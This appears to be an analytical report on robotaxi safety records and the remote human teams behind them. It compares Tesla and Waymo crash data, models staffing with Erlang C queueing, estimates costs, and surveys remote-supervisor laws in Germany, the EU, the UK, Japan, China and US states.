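One injury may contradict the claim that there were none. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists a federal report of a Tesla that drove over a pothole near a work zone in Dallas in September, at about 29 mph. One of its two riders claimed to have sought medical care. The entry doesn't record whether a monitor was aboard, but *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts one driverless crash that month that led to hospital treatment, probably this one. Tesla may not have counted hitting a pothole as a crash, or may not have accepted the rider's account.

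Tesla had made a bolder claim in July. Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, attributing any reported incidents to "other actors impacting us when we were stationary". That doesn't explain a crash in May, when a Tesla robotaxi in Houston hit a tree stump. A remote worker was driving at the time, so Tesla may not have blamed its system for the crash.

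Even so, the driverless record is much better than the 170-fold calculation would have predicted. Motorhead counts 24 driverless crashes in nearly 2 million miles through September, or about one per 80,000 miles. The monitored cars had crashed somewhat more often.

Injuries are a better test, because a monitor can't prevent many of the minor collisions that companies have to report, such as a pickup truck hitting a stopped Cybercab from behind. The monitored cars had two injury crashes in about 800,000 miles. A rate a hundred times higher would have meant nearly 800 injury crashes in the 3.11 million driverless miles, and there seems to have been one at most. So the software that Tesla ran without monitors can't have been making serious errors nearly that often. Tesla may have improved it a lot before removing the monitors, or the monitors may never have been catching many serious errors.

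Tesla also chose where and when to remove the monitors. Its driverless rides are mostly slow, in limited areas and off highways, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*. In the 43 robotaxi crash reports Tesla had filed by then, with and without monitors, the median speed before the crash was 1 mph. Starting with slow, limited service is sensible, but the results may not carry over to faster roads.

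Driverless crashes rose from three in July to nine in August and six in September, and Motorhead concludes that the robotaxis are getting less safe. But mileage rose faster. The fleet had driven about 400,000 driverless miles by late July and drove roughly 1.6 million more by the end of September, so the crash rate probably fell by about half. Both trends rest on too few crashes to be convincing.

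Comparisons with human drivers can also make driverless cars look worse than they are. Several outlets calculated in early 2026 that Tesla's monitored cars crashed about nine times as often as people, who have one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles. That human figure counts each crash once, but a crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average. As Waymo explains in the notes to its safety data, a fleet's record should be compared with the number of vehicles that crash, not the number of crashes. Nationally, about one vehicle crashes per 300,000 miles, which cuts the gap from ninefold to about fivefold. The remaining gap is also inflated, because robotaxi companies must report even slight contact, while human drivers often don't call the police about a dented bumper.

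### When the remote worker is the one who crashes

Remote workers were driving in five of the 43 Tesla crashes, including the one in Houston. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two that happened while monitors were still aboard. In July 2025, a monitor in Austin asked for assistance, and a remote worker took over, sped up and drove the car over a curb into a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote worker hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph.

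Two more crashes followed in August, both at very low speed. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* reports that a car in Dallas had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV, and hit the SUV when a remote worker moved it forward. In Austin, another remote worker hit a dumpster in an alley. Motorhead found that in four of the five cases, the car had stopped or couldn't proceed before the human took control.

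Tesla reported all five remote-driving crashes to NHTSA with its automated system "verified engaged", and two of the reports didn't identify a remote operator in the field provided. Anyone who totals the reports will therefore blame the software for crashes in which a person was driving. Motorhead found no description of remote driving during a crash in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. Tesla's five crashes don't show that remote driving is dangerous, because the company doesn't disclose how often its staff do it, and they were driving in places the software had already failed to handle.

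### Waymo took longer

Waymo built up its miles more slowly. According to Kothari, it took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles on public roads. Tesla went from its first monitored rides in Austin to its first unmonitored ones in seven months.

More supervised miles help only if the company uses them to find out what its supervisors are preventing. Waymo still restarts supervised driving when it changes its hardware. In July 2026, according to a Waymo post, the company was testing the Hyundai Ioniq 5 with a specialist present. At the same time, it was preparing to let cars it already trusted drive employees around four new cities with nobody at the wheel. Restarting supervised driving for the Ioniq 5 seems right, since new sensors in a new body might change *M*.

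### How many clean miles are enough

A record with no injuries or deaths is less informative than it looks when the fleet hasn't driven far. If an event happens at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is about:

*e*^(−*rn*)

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for *r*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the answer is:

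*r* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a fleet drives 3 million miles without an injury, its true injury rate is probably below one per million miles. This estimate comes from the rule of three, which divides three by the number of injury-free miles to get an upper bound with 95 percent confidence.

In July, Tesla's clean record was very weak evidence that its cars were safer than human drivers. Live in the Future, a blog, calculated that human drivers would have had a 35 percent chance of covering the same 380,000 miles without an incident. The evidence was much stronger by October. If Tesla's estimate of 9.1 expected injury crashes is right, a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had about a 1 in 9,000 chance of having none. If the Dallas pothole incident is counted, the fleet's chance of having at most one is about 1 in 900, so the record is still strong evidence. But Tesla's estimate for collisions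 with pedestrians and cyclists was little more than half a collision, so human drivers would probably have had none either.

Deaths are much harder. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.1 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a fleet does no worse, it would have to drive about 270 million miles without a death:

3 / (1.1 / 100,000,000) ≈ 273,000,000

A single death during those miles would raise the requirement to about 430 million miles. Tesla's 3.11 million driverless miles can only rule out a death rate above about 96 per 100 million miles, which is nearly 90 times the national average. Nobody thinks Tesla's cars are that dangerous, but that belief has to rest on evidence other than the death count.

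The rule also assumes that the rate *r* stayed constant. Robotaxi companies often change their software and expand to new roads, so past miles never fully represent the current car's driving.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo has far more data. Its latest analysis covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026, all without a human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

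| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance would have had 841 more crashes with injuries and 55 more with serious injuries or deaths.

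The Waymo figures come from the crash reports that NHTSA requires, and they include crashes that were someone else's fault. The human figures come from police records for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, because dense districts tend to have more crashes. It also adjusts the human injury rate upward, because NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32 percent of injury crashes.

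That last adjustment favors Waymo, but it doesn't matter much. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower. The rows for airbags and serious injuries have no such adjustment.

Outsiders can check much of this. Waymo publishes the crash identifiers and mileage data, and peer-reviewed journals have published its methods. The reinsurer Swiss Re has compared insurance claims instead of police reports, which avoids some of the reporting problems. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90 percent fewer than people driving recent models. The comparison is helpful but not fully independent, because Swiss Re worked with Waymo.

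Critics still have reasonable objections. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted by Fortune (2026), wrote that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than "an equivalent one driven by a human". The answer depends largely on what counts as equivalent, since the human average includes drunk or exhausted drivers and people in old cars with bad brakes. Waymo doesn't adjust for the time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

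Some of these could shrink the gap considerably, but probably not close it. If leaving out impaired and distracted drivers halved the human injury rate, Waymo's rate would still be about 64 percent lower. Some Waymos are also empty, which could lower their injury rate because there is nobody inside to hurt. But airbags deploy in empty Waymos too, and crashes that deploy airbags fell by as much as injuries did.

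The evidence is much weaker for freeways and for deaths. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them, so the 82 percent figure can't be used to answer the concerns that led California to bar its cars from freeways in November. Waymo also doesn't report deaths separately, and it acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough to test for a difference. Its total has just passed 270 million miles, but that threshold applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and even then reaching it shows only that the fleet is no worse than average.

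Waymo's current service on city streets, which includes a remote team, very probably injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

### A record for the car and its team

Waymo's cars drove 271 million miles without safety monitors, but remote agents were available to respond to the cars' requests for guidance. Waymo writes that remote assistance is "part of the reason Waymo has been able to scale its operations safely", so those miles are poor evidence that the cars don't need it. Nobody has published a comparable record for a large fleet without remote workers.

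The monitor formula doesn't directly apply to remote assistants, because they don't catch errors in real time, but a similar calculation shows how much they would have to contribute for their removal to erase Waymo's safety advantage. Waymo's cars have 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. Suppose the cars send one request every 100 miles, an invented figure because Waymo withholds the real one. They would then send 10,000 requests per million miles. Removing the team would erase the whole advantage only if about 1 in 3,200 of those requests, left unanswered, ended in an injury crash.

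That seems too high if most of the cars are stationary or crawling when they request help, and some of the requests are about litter in the cabin. But for crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the advantage is only 0.2 per million miles, and it would disappear if 1 in 50,000 requests led to such a crash. A rate that low is much harder to rule out. It might not take many cases of a car misjudging a closed lane, or standing unlit in an intersection after dark, to cause a serious crash.

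The part of the record most likely to remain without human help is split-second collision avoidance, as in Santa Monica, where no remote worker could have braked in time. Waymo's breakdown by type of crash suggests that much of its advantage over human drivers comes from these situations. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the human benchmark, and seven with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected.

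Simulations support this too. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

Still, a remote team could be preventing some of these emergencies before they begin. A car that requests help finding the open lane may avoid meeting oncoming traffic a few seconds later, but the data won't show the crash that was prevented. Without a team, the car would also have to stop more often or take more risks. If engineers let it take more risks, it would be driving less cautiously than it did when it earned its good record at intersections.

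The safety record covers ambiguous scenes and blocked roads poorly, with or without a remote team. A Waymo that illegally passes a school bus without touching anyone adds nothing to the injury count. Tesla's report has the same gap. NHTSA is looking into claims that its robotaxis sped near schools, and none of the claims involved a collision. Waymo does count crashes in which somebody hits its stopped car. But if a driver swerves around that car and hits a cyclist, Waymo leaves the crash out of the comparison, because police data don't count vehicles that nobody touched. If a stalled robotaxi makes an ambulance ten minutes late, the record omits the delay because there was no crash.

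Remote workers matter most in these situations, so a fleet could lose its team, block far more streets and keep nearly the same injury rate. Something like this happened briefly during the San Francisco blackout, when human answers slowed down and cars stood still. That is mildly reassuring about collisions, though a car built to run without a team might not wait. A company planning to operate without human answers would need to test its cars with those answers withheld, and to measure how long cars block streets and how often they break traffic rules, as well as injuries.

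## How many remote workers a fleet needs, and the case for having none

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any given time. They supported 3,000 cars, which drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, counting the Event Response Team.

Seventy is the number of Waymo agents on duty at one time, although Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* treats it as the same as the number employed. Filling one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Waymo would therefore need nearly 300 agents to keep 70 on duty, and more to cover holidays and sickness.

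The fleet has grown since then. Jalopnik reported over 3,800 cars in September, and Waymo's November recall covered 4,488. Waymo doesn't appear to have published a newer agent count, so outsiders can't tell whether the ratio of agents to cars has changed.

The ratio also depends on whether one counts the whole fleet or only the cars that are driving. Assuming Waymo's cars average 12 mph while on the road, about 2,000 of the 3,000 must be driving at any moment to cover four million miles a week, which is about 28 per agent.

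None of the other six companies that replied to Senator Edward Markey gave a headcount. Tesla had more than 1,300 robotaxis in early December, according to a crowd-sourced count that Kothari cites, but the company hasn't disclosed how many people support them.

Cruise told CNBC in November 2023, shortly after California suspended its permits, that it had roughly one remote agent for every 15 to 20 driverless cars and that a car received help every four to five miles.

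Chinese companies publish their ratios of cars to remote operators to show investors that costs are falling. WeRide reported 40 to one for 2025, up from 10 to one a year earlier, according to Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026). Pony.ai reported 20 to one. Regulation may explain part of WeRide's improvement. Chinese regulators long required about one operator for every three cars but have relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*. In Saudi Arabia, WeRide still has one operator for every three cars.

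### What the companies won't disclose

All seven companies declined to tell Markey how often their cars need help. Waymo and Tesla called such figures trade secrets. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies. May Mobility argued that the numbers "could be misleading" because its rate keeps changing and companies count sessions differently. That is a fair point, since one company may count a check for litter in the cabin that another leaves out, but a company could publish its definition along with its number.

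Waymo wrote that requests per mile have fallen materially, so requests grow more slowly than miles. Motional wrote that unusual stationary obstacles went from about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent now.

Motional's figures are shares, so they don't show that its cars need less help overall. Suppose there were 100 interactions in some period in 2022, 90 of them about stationary obstacles. The shares Motional disclosed would fit a current total of about 11 if the other interactions stayed at 10, or about 106 if they rose to 100.

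Waymo's staffing figures put an upper limit on how much help its cars can be getting. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. Divided among 400,000 rides, that is 106 seconds of agent time per ride, or 10.6 seconds per mile, even if no agent is ever idle. If each request takes 30 seconds, the cars can get an answer at most about once every three miles.

Human Progress concludes that the system handles the vast majority of driving situations by itself. Measured by time, that must be right, since an agent can't be helping for more than a few percent of a typical ride. But the staffing figures can't measure how much that help matters. The agent who gave the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin probably took only a few seconds to give it.

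Waymo's true request rate could also be far below this limit. If its cars sent one request for help every 100 miles and each request took 30 seconds to handle, only two agents would be busy on average. Waymo would then be employing far more people than it needed on an ordinary day, perhaps to cover surges or because some requests take much longer.

### Staffing as a queue

Remote assistance works much like a call center. Requests arrive at random, a limited number of people answer them, and the rest wait. The average number of busy workers is:

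*a* = cars × requests per hour × hours per request

Suppose that each car sends two requests an hour, averaged over the whole day, and that each takes an agent 30 seconds. Both inputs are assumptions. They imply about one request every four miles for Waymo, close to the rate that Cruise gave in 2023, but Waymo's real rate could be far lower. With 3,000 cars, the average is:

3,000 × 2 × 30/3,600 = 50 busy agents

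Fifty agents wouldn't be enough, because requests don't arrive evenly. Some minutes bring more than 50 agents can handle, and the slack in quieter minutes can't be saved for later. Call centers estimate the delay with a formula named after Agner Krarup Erlang, a Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges. For *n* workers, where *n* is greater than *a*, the Erlang C formula gives the chance that a request has to wait:

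*P* = *X* / (*S* + *X*)

*S* = Σ *a*^*k* / *k*!, for *k* from 0 to *n* − 1

*X* = (*a*^*n* / *n*!) × *n* / (*n* − *a*)

*S* covers the situations in which at least one worker is free, and *X* covers those in which everyone is busy. If a request takes *t* seconds to answer, the average wait across all requests is:

*P* × *t* / (*n* − *a*)

With 70 agents, of whom 50 are busy on average, about 1 request in 200 has to wait. The average wait across all requests is less than a hundredth of a second.

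A small fleet needs many more workers per car to answer as reliably as a large one. The table gives the smallest team that keeps the chance of waiting below 1 in 200, with the same cars and the same requests throughout.

| Cars | Workers busy on average | Workers needed | Cars per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| 300 | 5 | 13 | 23 |
| 3,000 | 50 | 70 | 43 |
| 30,000 | 500 | 560 | 54 |

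A fleet of 30 cars needs four remote workers in case several cars need help at once, but each worker is busy only one-eighth of the time. In a fleet of 3,000, cars that need less help than usual largely offset those that need more, and the workers are busy 71 percent of the time. Operations researchers call this pooling, and *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026) cites work by Benjaafar and colleagues that studies it for remote drivers.

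The ratio therefore goes from about 1:8 to 1:43 without any improvement in the cars. It can also rank fleets in the wrong order. If the cars in the 3,000-car fleet requested help twice as often as those in the 30-car fleet, the large fleet would need 128 agents, or one for every 23 cars. The ratio would still make its cars look about three times as independent as the small fleet's.

Fleet size may also explain much of the difference between Cruise's 15 to 20 cars per agent in 2023 and Waymo's 43. Cruise had fewer than 1,000 cars, and the model gives 23 cars per agent for a fleet of 300. WeRide's 2025 figures are a clearer reason not to read too much into the ratio, since the company had 40 cars per operator overall but three in Saudi Arabia.

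If each car needs 60 seconds of help per hour, one worker can support at most 60 cars, however large the fleet grows. Supporting more would require cars that need help less often or workers who respond faster, and timing workers more strictly has its own risks.

The model overstates the efficiency of large teams because it assumes that any worker can answer any request. Waymo certifies its agents for particular types of request. If half of the requests needed one certification, half needed another and no agent had both, Waymo would need two groups of 40, or 80 agents instead of 70. The model also does not account for cars resolving some requests before anyone answers, which may reduce the workload considerably.

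### When many cars ask at once

Erlang's formula assumes that requests are independent, so it fails when one event prompts hundreds of cars to ask the same question. Suppose that the 829 Waymos caught in the San Francisco blackout all ask for help 20 times an hour and the other 2,171 cars in a fleet of 3,000 still ask twice. The average number of busy agents would then have to be:

(829 × 20 + 2,171 × 2) × 30/3,600 ≈ 174

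A team of 70 can't keep up. Under the formula, the line would grow forever, but in practice its length is limited because a car waiting for one answer usually doesn't send another question. If the cars in the blackout drive for three minutes between questions and the others for 30, the average wait settles at nearly seven minutes. The cars in the blackout would spend about 70 percent of their time waiting for or receiving help.

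The company would need about 210 agents to make waits as rare as on an ordinary day. Keeping that many on duty all year would triple the wage bill, and nearly all of the extra agents would have little to do. Calling in extra staff when needed, or changing the requests the cars send, would cost less.

Zoox told Markey in a letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time. When necessary, it activates more staff, moves sessions to another center or reduces the number of robotaxis available to riders. The last measure stops new trips from adding to the load but doesn't help passengers already in a car.

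Waymo forecasts its staffing needs by city, time of day and expected mileage. That should work well for busy periods that recur every week, such as Friday nights, but it can't predict an event like a substation fire.

### What a remote team costs

Cost is the most obvious reason to remove the team. Suppose that a remote worker costs $30 an hour. This is an assumption, but it is close to the $29 an hour that Jalopnik reports for a contractor who parked and charged Waymos at San Francisco-area depots. Staffing 70 posts around the clock would cost:

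70 × 168 × $30 = $352,800 a week

Spread over four million miles, that is about 9 cents a mile, or 88 cents a ride. A safety monitor in every car would cost much more. At the same wage and an average speed of 12 mph:

$30 / 12 = $2.50 a mile

Replacing the in-car monitors with a remote team therefore saves about $2.41 a mile, which is more than 96 percent of the possible saving. Removing the remote team as well saves the remaining 9 cents.

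The real cost could be higher or lower than 9 cents a mile. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, where wages are much lower, but the company also pays for supervisors, offices, training and software. Even if these expenses doubled the cost, it would be 18 cents a mile.

Even at nine cents, remote staffing costs about $18 million a year for 70 posts and about $147 million for the 30,000-car fleet in the table. Companies that compete on price will want to save that money.

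Cost per mile is a much stronger argument for having no remote workers when the fleet is small. If each car drives as far as a Waymo, four workers for 30 cars cost about 50 cents a mile. But a startup has more reason to share remote workers than to drop them. It could support several cities from one center, or hire a contractor that answers requests for several fleets, if the workers can learn each system.

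Removing the team also adds costs, because some cars that would have received remote advice will need a roadside worker to recover them. If each recovery costs $100, the $352,800 saved each week would pay for about 3,500 recoveries. At two requests per car per hour, the 3,000 cars send about a million requests a week, so removing the team would lose money if more than about 1 in 290 requests led to an extra recovery. That estimate doesn't include lost fares, delayed passengers or blocked streets.

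Other savings may be easier to find. Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, describes a 2024 cost model by Leah Kaplan, Lola Nurullaeva and John Paul Helveston, based partly on interviews with 27 experts. In that model, how heavily the cars are used and how far they drive each year mattered most to whether robotaxis could compete. If a car's fixed costs were a hypothetical $1 a mile, driving it 10 percent farther each year would cut them by 9 cents a mile, as much as removing the whole remote team would save.

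### The jobs that remain

The same model suggests that replacing conventional taxis with robotaxis would cut frontline jobs by 57 to 76 percent. Salvador cautions that this range depends on assumed staffing ratios and is not a count of jobs already lost.

The remote team is a small part of that remainder. At 12 mph, human drivers would need about 333,000 hours a week to cover Waymo's four million miles. Its remote agents work 11,760 hours a week, about 3.5 percent of that. If the model's range applied to Waymo, remote agents would account for roughly 8 to 15 percent of the remaining frontline work, so removing them would leave most of the workforce in place.

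Many of the other jobs involve physical work on the cars. Jalopnik reports that each of Waymo's depots has about 70 workers, who charge the cars, collect their data, fix faults and clean up after passengers. Waymo told Markey that it also creates work for mechanics, electricians, security staff and drivers who test its technology. Burleigh (2026) reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, expects the company to keep needing technicians and operators.

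A taxi driver does many of these jobs between fares, and also drives, navigates, helps with luggage and decides whether a passenger is ill. In *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions*, Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2026) studied what happens to such tasks when a taxi service automates the driving. They found that a company may distribute the tasks among several jobs, consolidate them into one job, or create new jobs to support the automated system, a pattern they call scaffolding.

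Remote assistance is a form of scaffolding, and some of it might become unnecessary as the software improves. If the software could interpret traffic cones, for example, nobody would need to answer questions about them. But the Event Response Team, which is part of the 70, also talks to riders and police and arranges towing. Unless Waymo left those calls unanswered, another team would have to do that work, and Waymo would save less than 9 cents.

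The News International's *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI* quotes Koopman, who expects people to have a role in the cars' behavior and safety "for the foreseeable future" because even advanced AI can't predict everything that might happen on the road. Even if Koopman is right, some fleets may not need people to answer individual cars. Waymo's staff can already mark a district as blacked out instead of answering every car there. This still takes people, but the number needed no longer grows with the number of requests.

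### A failure that every car shares

Every car in a fleet relies on the same remote team, so if the team's software or network fails, all the cars lose remote help at once. Such a failure may have stopped Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan, though Baidu hasn't confirmed the cause. If each car could handle every situation by itself, a failure at the remote team's office couldn't strand the fleet.

Companies reduce this risk by having several centers. Waymo has four, and work moves automatically to another if one fails. Tesla's staff in Palo Alto back up those in Austin.

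How well this works depends on how many agents have time to spare. Suppose Waymo's 70 agents are divided equally among the four centers, with an average of 50 busy. If one center fails, about 52 agents remain. They can keep up, but 70 percent of requests have to wait, and the average wait across all requests is about ten seconds. If a network fault cuts off both Philippine centers, the 35 remaining agents can't keep up until more people come on duty.

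Without a remote team, the cars would still share software and maps, so they would not be independent of one another. There would also be no remote workers who could keep the rest of the fleet away from a closure that the first cars misread.

This is also a weak argument for abolishing remote teams. A team is a shared point of failure only if the cars can't manage without it. The risk of losing the team is a strong reason to build cars that keep driving, or park somewhere sensible, when no answer comes. Once a company has done that, an outage does little damage, and the team can still help the rest of the time.

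### Dependence on the network

A remote team is useful only where the cars can connect to it. Tunnels, underground garages and rural roads can have poor mobile coverage, and networks get crowded at the kinds of events that cars have trouble handling.

The companies respond to a lost connection in different ways. Motional brings the car to a safe state, out of caution and so that its staff can keep track of the fleet. Nuro's cars also come to a safe state after a total loss of connection. Waymo's cars look for a place to pull over if they can't maintain a stable connection. Zoox says its system can operate fully without a connection.

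Stopping for every lost connection would interrupt many trips. If a car lost its link for long enough to end the trip once every 10,000 miles, a fleet driving four million miles a week would have 400 interrupted trips a week, even though the cars might have been driving without difficulty.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that these stops show the cars' reliance on timely information from remote workers. That is fair when a car can't proceed until a remote worker answers its query, but less convincing when a car that was driving normally stops because of company policy. The car may be able to continue, and the company may simply want someone to be able to reach the passenger.

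A fleet without remote assistance could relax that policy, but it would still need a network. Robotaxis use it to receive bookings, new destinations and reports of closed roads, and passengers use it to call for help. When a Waymo detects a collision, it is designed to alert staff in about a tenth of a second, although the car should pull over whether or not anyone confirms the crash. Engineers can build cars that depend on the network only for such things, even for a fleet that keeps its remote staff. These cars could drive through a dead zone and exchange any missed messages afterwards.

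### Exposure to intruders

An intruder might try to misuse any connection that lets staff influence a car, and a remote assistance system connects to the whole fleet. Employees could also misuse their access. Markey's office adds that centers abroad may operate under foreign data-protection and security laws instead of American ones.

The companies describe fairly conventional defenses, such as encrypting the connection, requiring staff to prove their identity in more than one way, and limiting what each account can do. May Mobility's system also blocks commands that have expired. The most important protection may be the vehicle's design. Aurora's trucks have no function for remote steering, braking or acceleration, so Interiano argues that neither the company's staff nor an outsider can drive one remotely. Tesla does allow remote driving, but it limits the speed, which reduces the harm an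 intruder could do.

Closing the connection would eliminate this risk, which adding centers or staff can't do. Unlike the other arguments, this one supports removing remote assistance, not just making cars able to operate without it.

But remote assistance is only one way for an attacker to reach the car, and probably not the most powerful. Companies send software updates that can change how the car drives. They can also change its destination, close an area to it or take it out of service. A fleet operator will want most of these functions even without remote assistance. Removing the remote team would therefore make the system somewhat harder to attack, but it would also remove people who might notice a car behaving strangely.

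### Cars with no fleet behind them

A robotaxi company has depots, roadside workers and a business reason to respond to its cars at any hour, but a family that owns a driverless car has none of these. Some therefore argue that driverless cars will have to work without a remote team if they are to replace ordinary cars.

Tesla is about to test this with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. In November 2026, it began inviting selected customers to buy one for $29,990, and it plans the first deliveries for December in Austin. According to *Tesla Cybercab now on sale for personal use in the US* (2026), the car won't operate without a $299 monthly subscription.

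The subscription includes remote support and roadside assistance, with towing of up to about 50 miles. The car works only in areas that Tesla enables, and Tesla can also restrict it by road type or weather. The company can remotely locate the car, take control of it or put it in a safe state. An owner can move the car at up to 2 mph with manual controls, but these controls aren't meant for public roads.

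The Cybercab has a private owner, but Tesla still operates it. At Tesla's shareholder meeting on December 3, Elon Musk said the company hadn't finished the software that an individual needs to use the car "and not have it get stuck somewhere and be unable to rescue it". Levin reports in *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says* that Musk expected the software in a week or two. Tesla evidently has to solve the problem of cars getting stuck before an ordinary household can own one.

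Tesla may let cars it has already sold drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but at first only in its robotaxi network and within its service areas, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026).

Supporting private cars remotely needn't be very expensive. Suppose an owner's car drives for an hour a day and makes two 30-second requests for help in that time. Over a year it uses about six hours of a remote worker's time, which costs $183 at $30 an hour, or $15 a month, about 5 percent of Tesla's subscription. The real cost would be higher, because many owners drive to work at the same time and the company would need enough workers for the rush. If a million such cars made a tenth of their daily requests in the busiest hour, nearly 1,700 workers would be busy at once.

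The owner could also answer some of the questions. A passenger looking through the windshield has a better view of a delivery van than someone in an office, and there is no network delay. But the passenger may be asleep, drunk or a young child, and sometimes the car is empty. A Cybercab, for example, can drive itself to the service center and back for scheduled servicing.

It is still unclear who would be responsible if such an answer led to a crash. Tesla requires Cybercab owners to buy their own insurance, although its software does all the driving. Muller (2026) found in *Tesla's Cybercab* that it is uncertain which insurers will cover these cars and how Tesla and the owner will divide the liability.

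A better argument for independence from remote workers is that cars often outlast companies' commitments to support them. Many people keep a car for more than ten years, and Tesla can change the subscription terms or shrink the area where the car works. When General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, no private owners were left with driverless cars that had lost remote support. If the company behind a privately owned car without a steering wheel shut down its remote service, the car might still drive well until a confusing set of traffic cones stopped it, and the owner would be unable to take over.

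## Where the law requires a remote human

In some places, the law would require a remote team even for a car that never needed advice. Germany and Japan require a supervisor, and California requires staff who answer when a police officer or firefighter calls. Some of these duties make up for weaknesses in the software, so better software could make them unnecessary. Others ensure that the police have someone to talk to or that a court has someone to hold responsible.

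| Place | Who has to be available | What they must be able to do | Fixed ratio? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | A technical supervisor | Approve maneuvers, switch off automated driving, contact passengers | No |
| EU vehicle approval | Nobody, unless the maker's safety concept relies on remote staff | Help the car without driving it | No |
| UK | A licensed operator | Detect problems and respond to them | Not in the Act |
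| Japan | A supervisor, aboard or remote | Watch the monitoring equipment, respond to police and crashes | Not in the Act |
| China (2023 guidance) | A safety officer, aboard or remote | Handle emergencies, including taking over the car | One per three cars, since relaxed |
| California | Staff who answer emergency officials | Stop the car, or move it as officials direct | No |
| Texas and Arizona | A fleet support specialist | Talk to emergency services | No |

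### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has allowed Level 4 cars in approved areas since 2021. Its Road Traffic Act requires each car to have a technical supervisor, who must be a person, not a company. The car must be able to drive without constant monitoring, so the supervisor is on call, like a remote assistant.

The supervisor's approval matters most when a car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule. The car must first reach a minimal risk condition, then propose a maneuver and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. If a fallen branch blocks the lane, for example, even a perfect driving system would have to ask the supervisor before crossing the solid line into an empty oncoming lane.

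The supervisor also has to contact the passengers after such a stop and take any steps needed for road safety. The car's "keeper", usually the company that runs it, must make sure somebody does this work. The Act does not specify how many cars one supervisor can oversee.

The car must also enter a minimal risk condition if it loses its radio link to the supervisor. A keeper who wants approval for an operating area must prove that the supervisor can deactivate the system and approve maneuvers there "at all times". The digital industry association Bitkom objects to that phrase in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), arguing that brief interruptions, such as when a car switches networks, happen regularly and don't make the driving unsafe. It wants the law to accept reliable overall performance with suitable backups.

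Bitkom is probably right about brief interruptions. A strict reading would also mean that if a mobile network failed across a city, cars that could otherwise keep driving would all have to stop, much as Baidu's may have done in Wuhan.

Bitkom's other main request is to let a company serve as the supervisor and divide the tasks among its staff. This would make large fleets easier to run. It wouldn't necessarily leave crash victims worse off, because the keeper is liable for damage even when not at fault. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report from the German parliament's research service, this rule fully protects victims, and the harder question is how insurers and manufacturers should divide the cost afterwards.

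The German rules suit fleets much better than private owners. The 2021 bill printed by the Deutscher Bundestag assumed that private citizens would not keep such cars in the foreseeable future. Bitkom thinks private owners could not in practice carry out the keeper's duties, which include an extended check before departure. Someone who bought a car like Tesla's Cybercab in Germany would also need a supervisor for it.

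### Elsewhere in Europe and Asia

The EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, don't require remote staff. They define a "remote intervention operator" who can help if the manufacturer's safety concept includes one, but may not drive the car. A manufacturer could win approval for a car that needs no remote help. But each country still decides how people may use approved vehicles, and Germany would require a supervisor for this one. The German research service reported that, as of May 2026, EU approval was available only for small series of up to 1,500 vehicles.

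Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts the responsibility on organizations. An "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for how the car drives, and on journeys with nobody aboard who could take over, a licensed operator has to detect problems and respond to them. The Act itself doesn't require a particular person to approve maneuvers, and the operator could presumably automate much of the work. Ministers still have to settle much of the detail in regulations, and the government has been aiming to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027.

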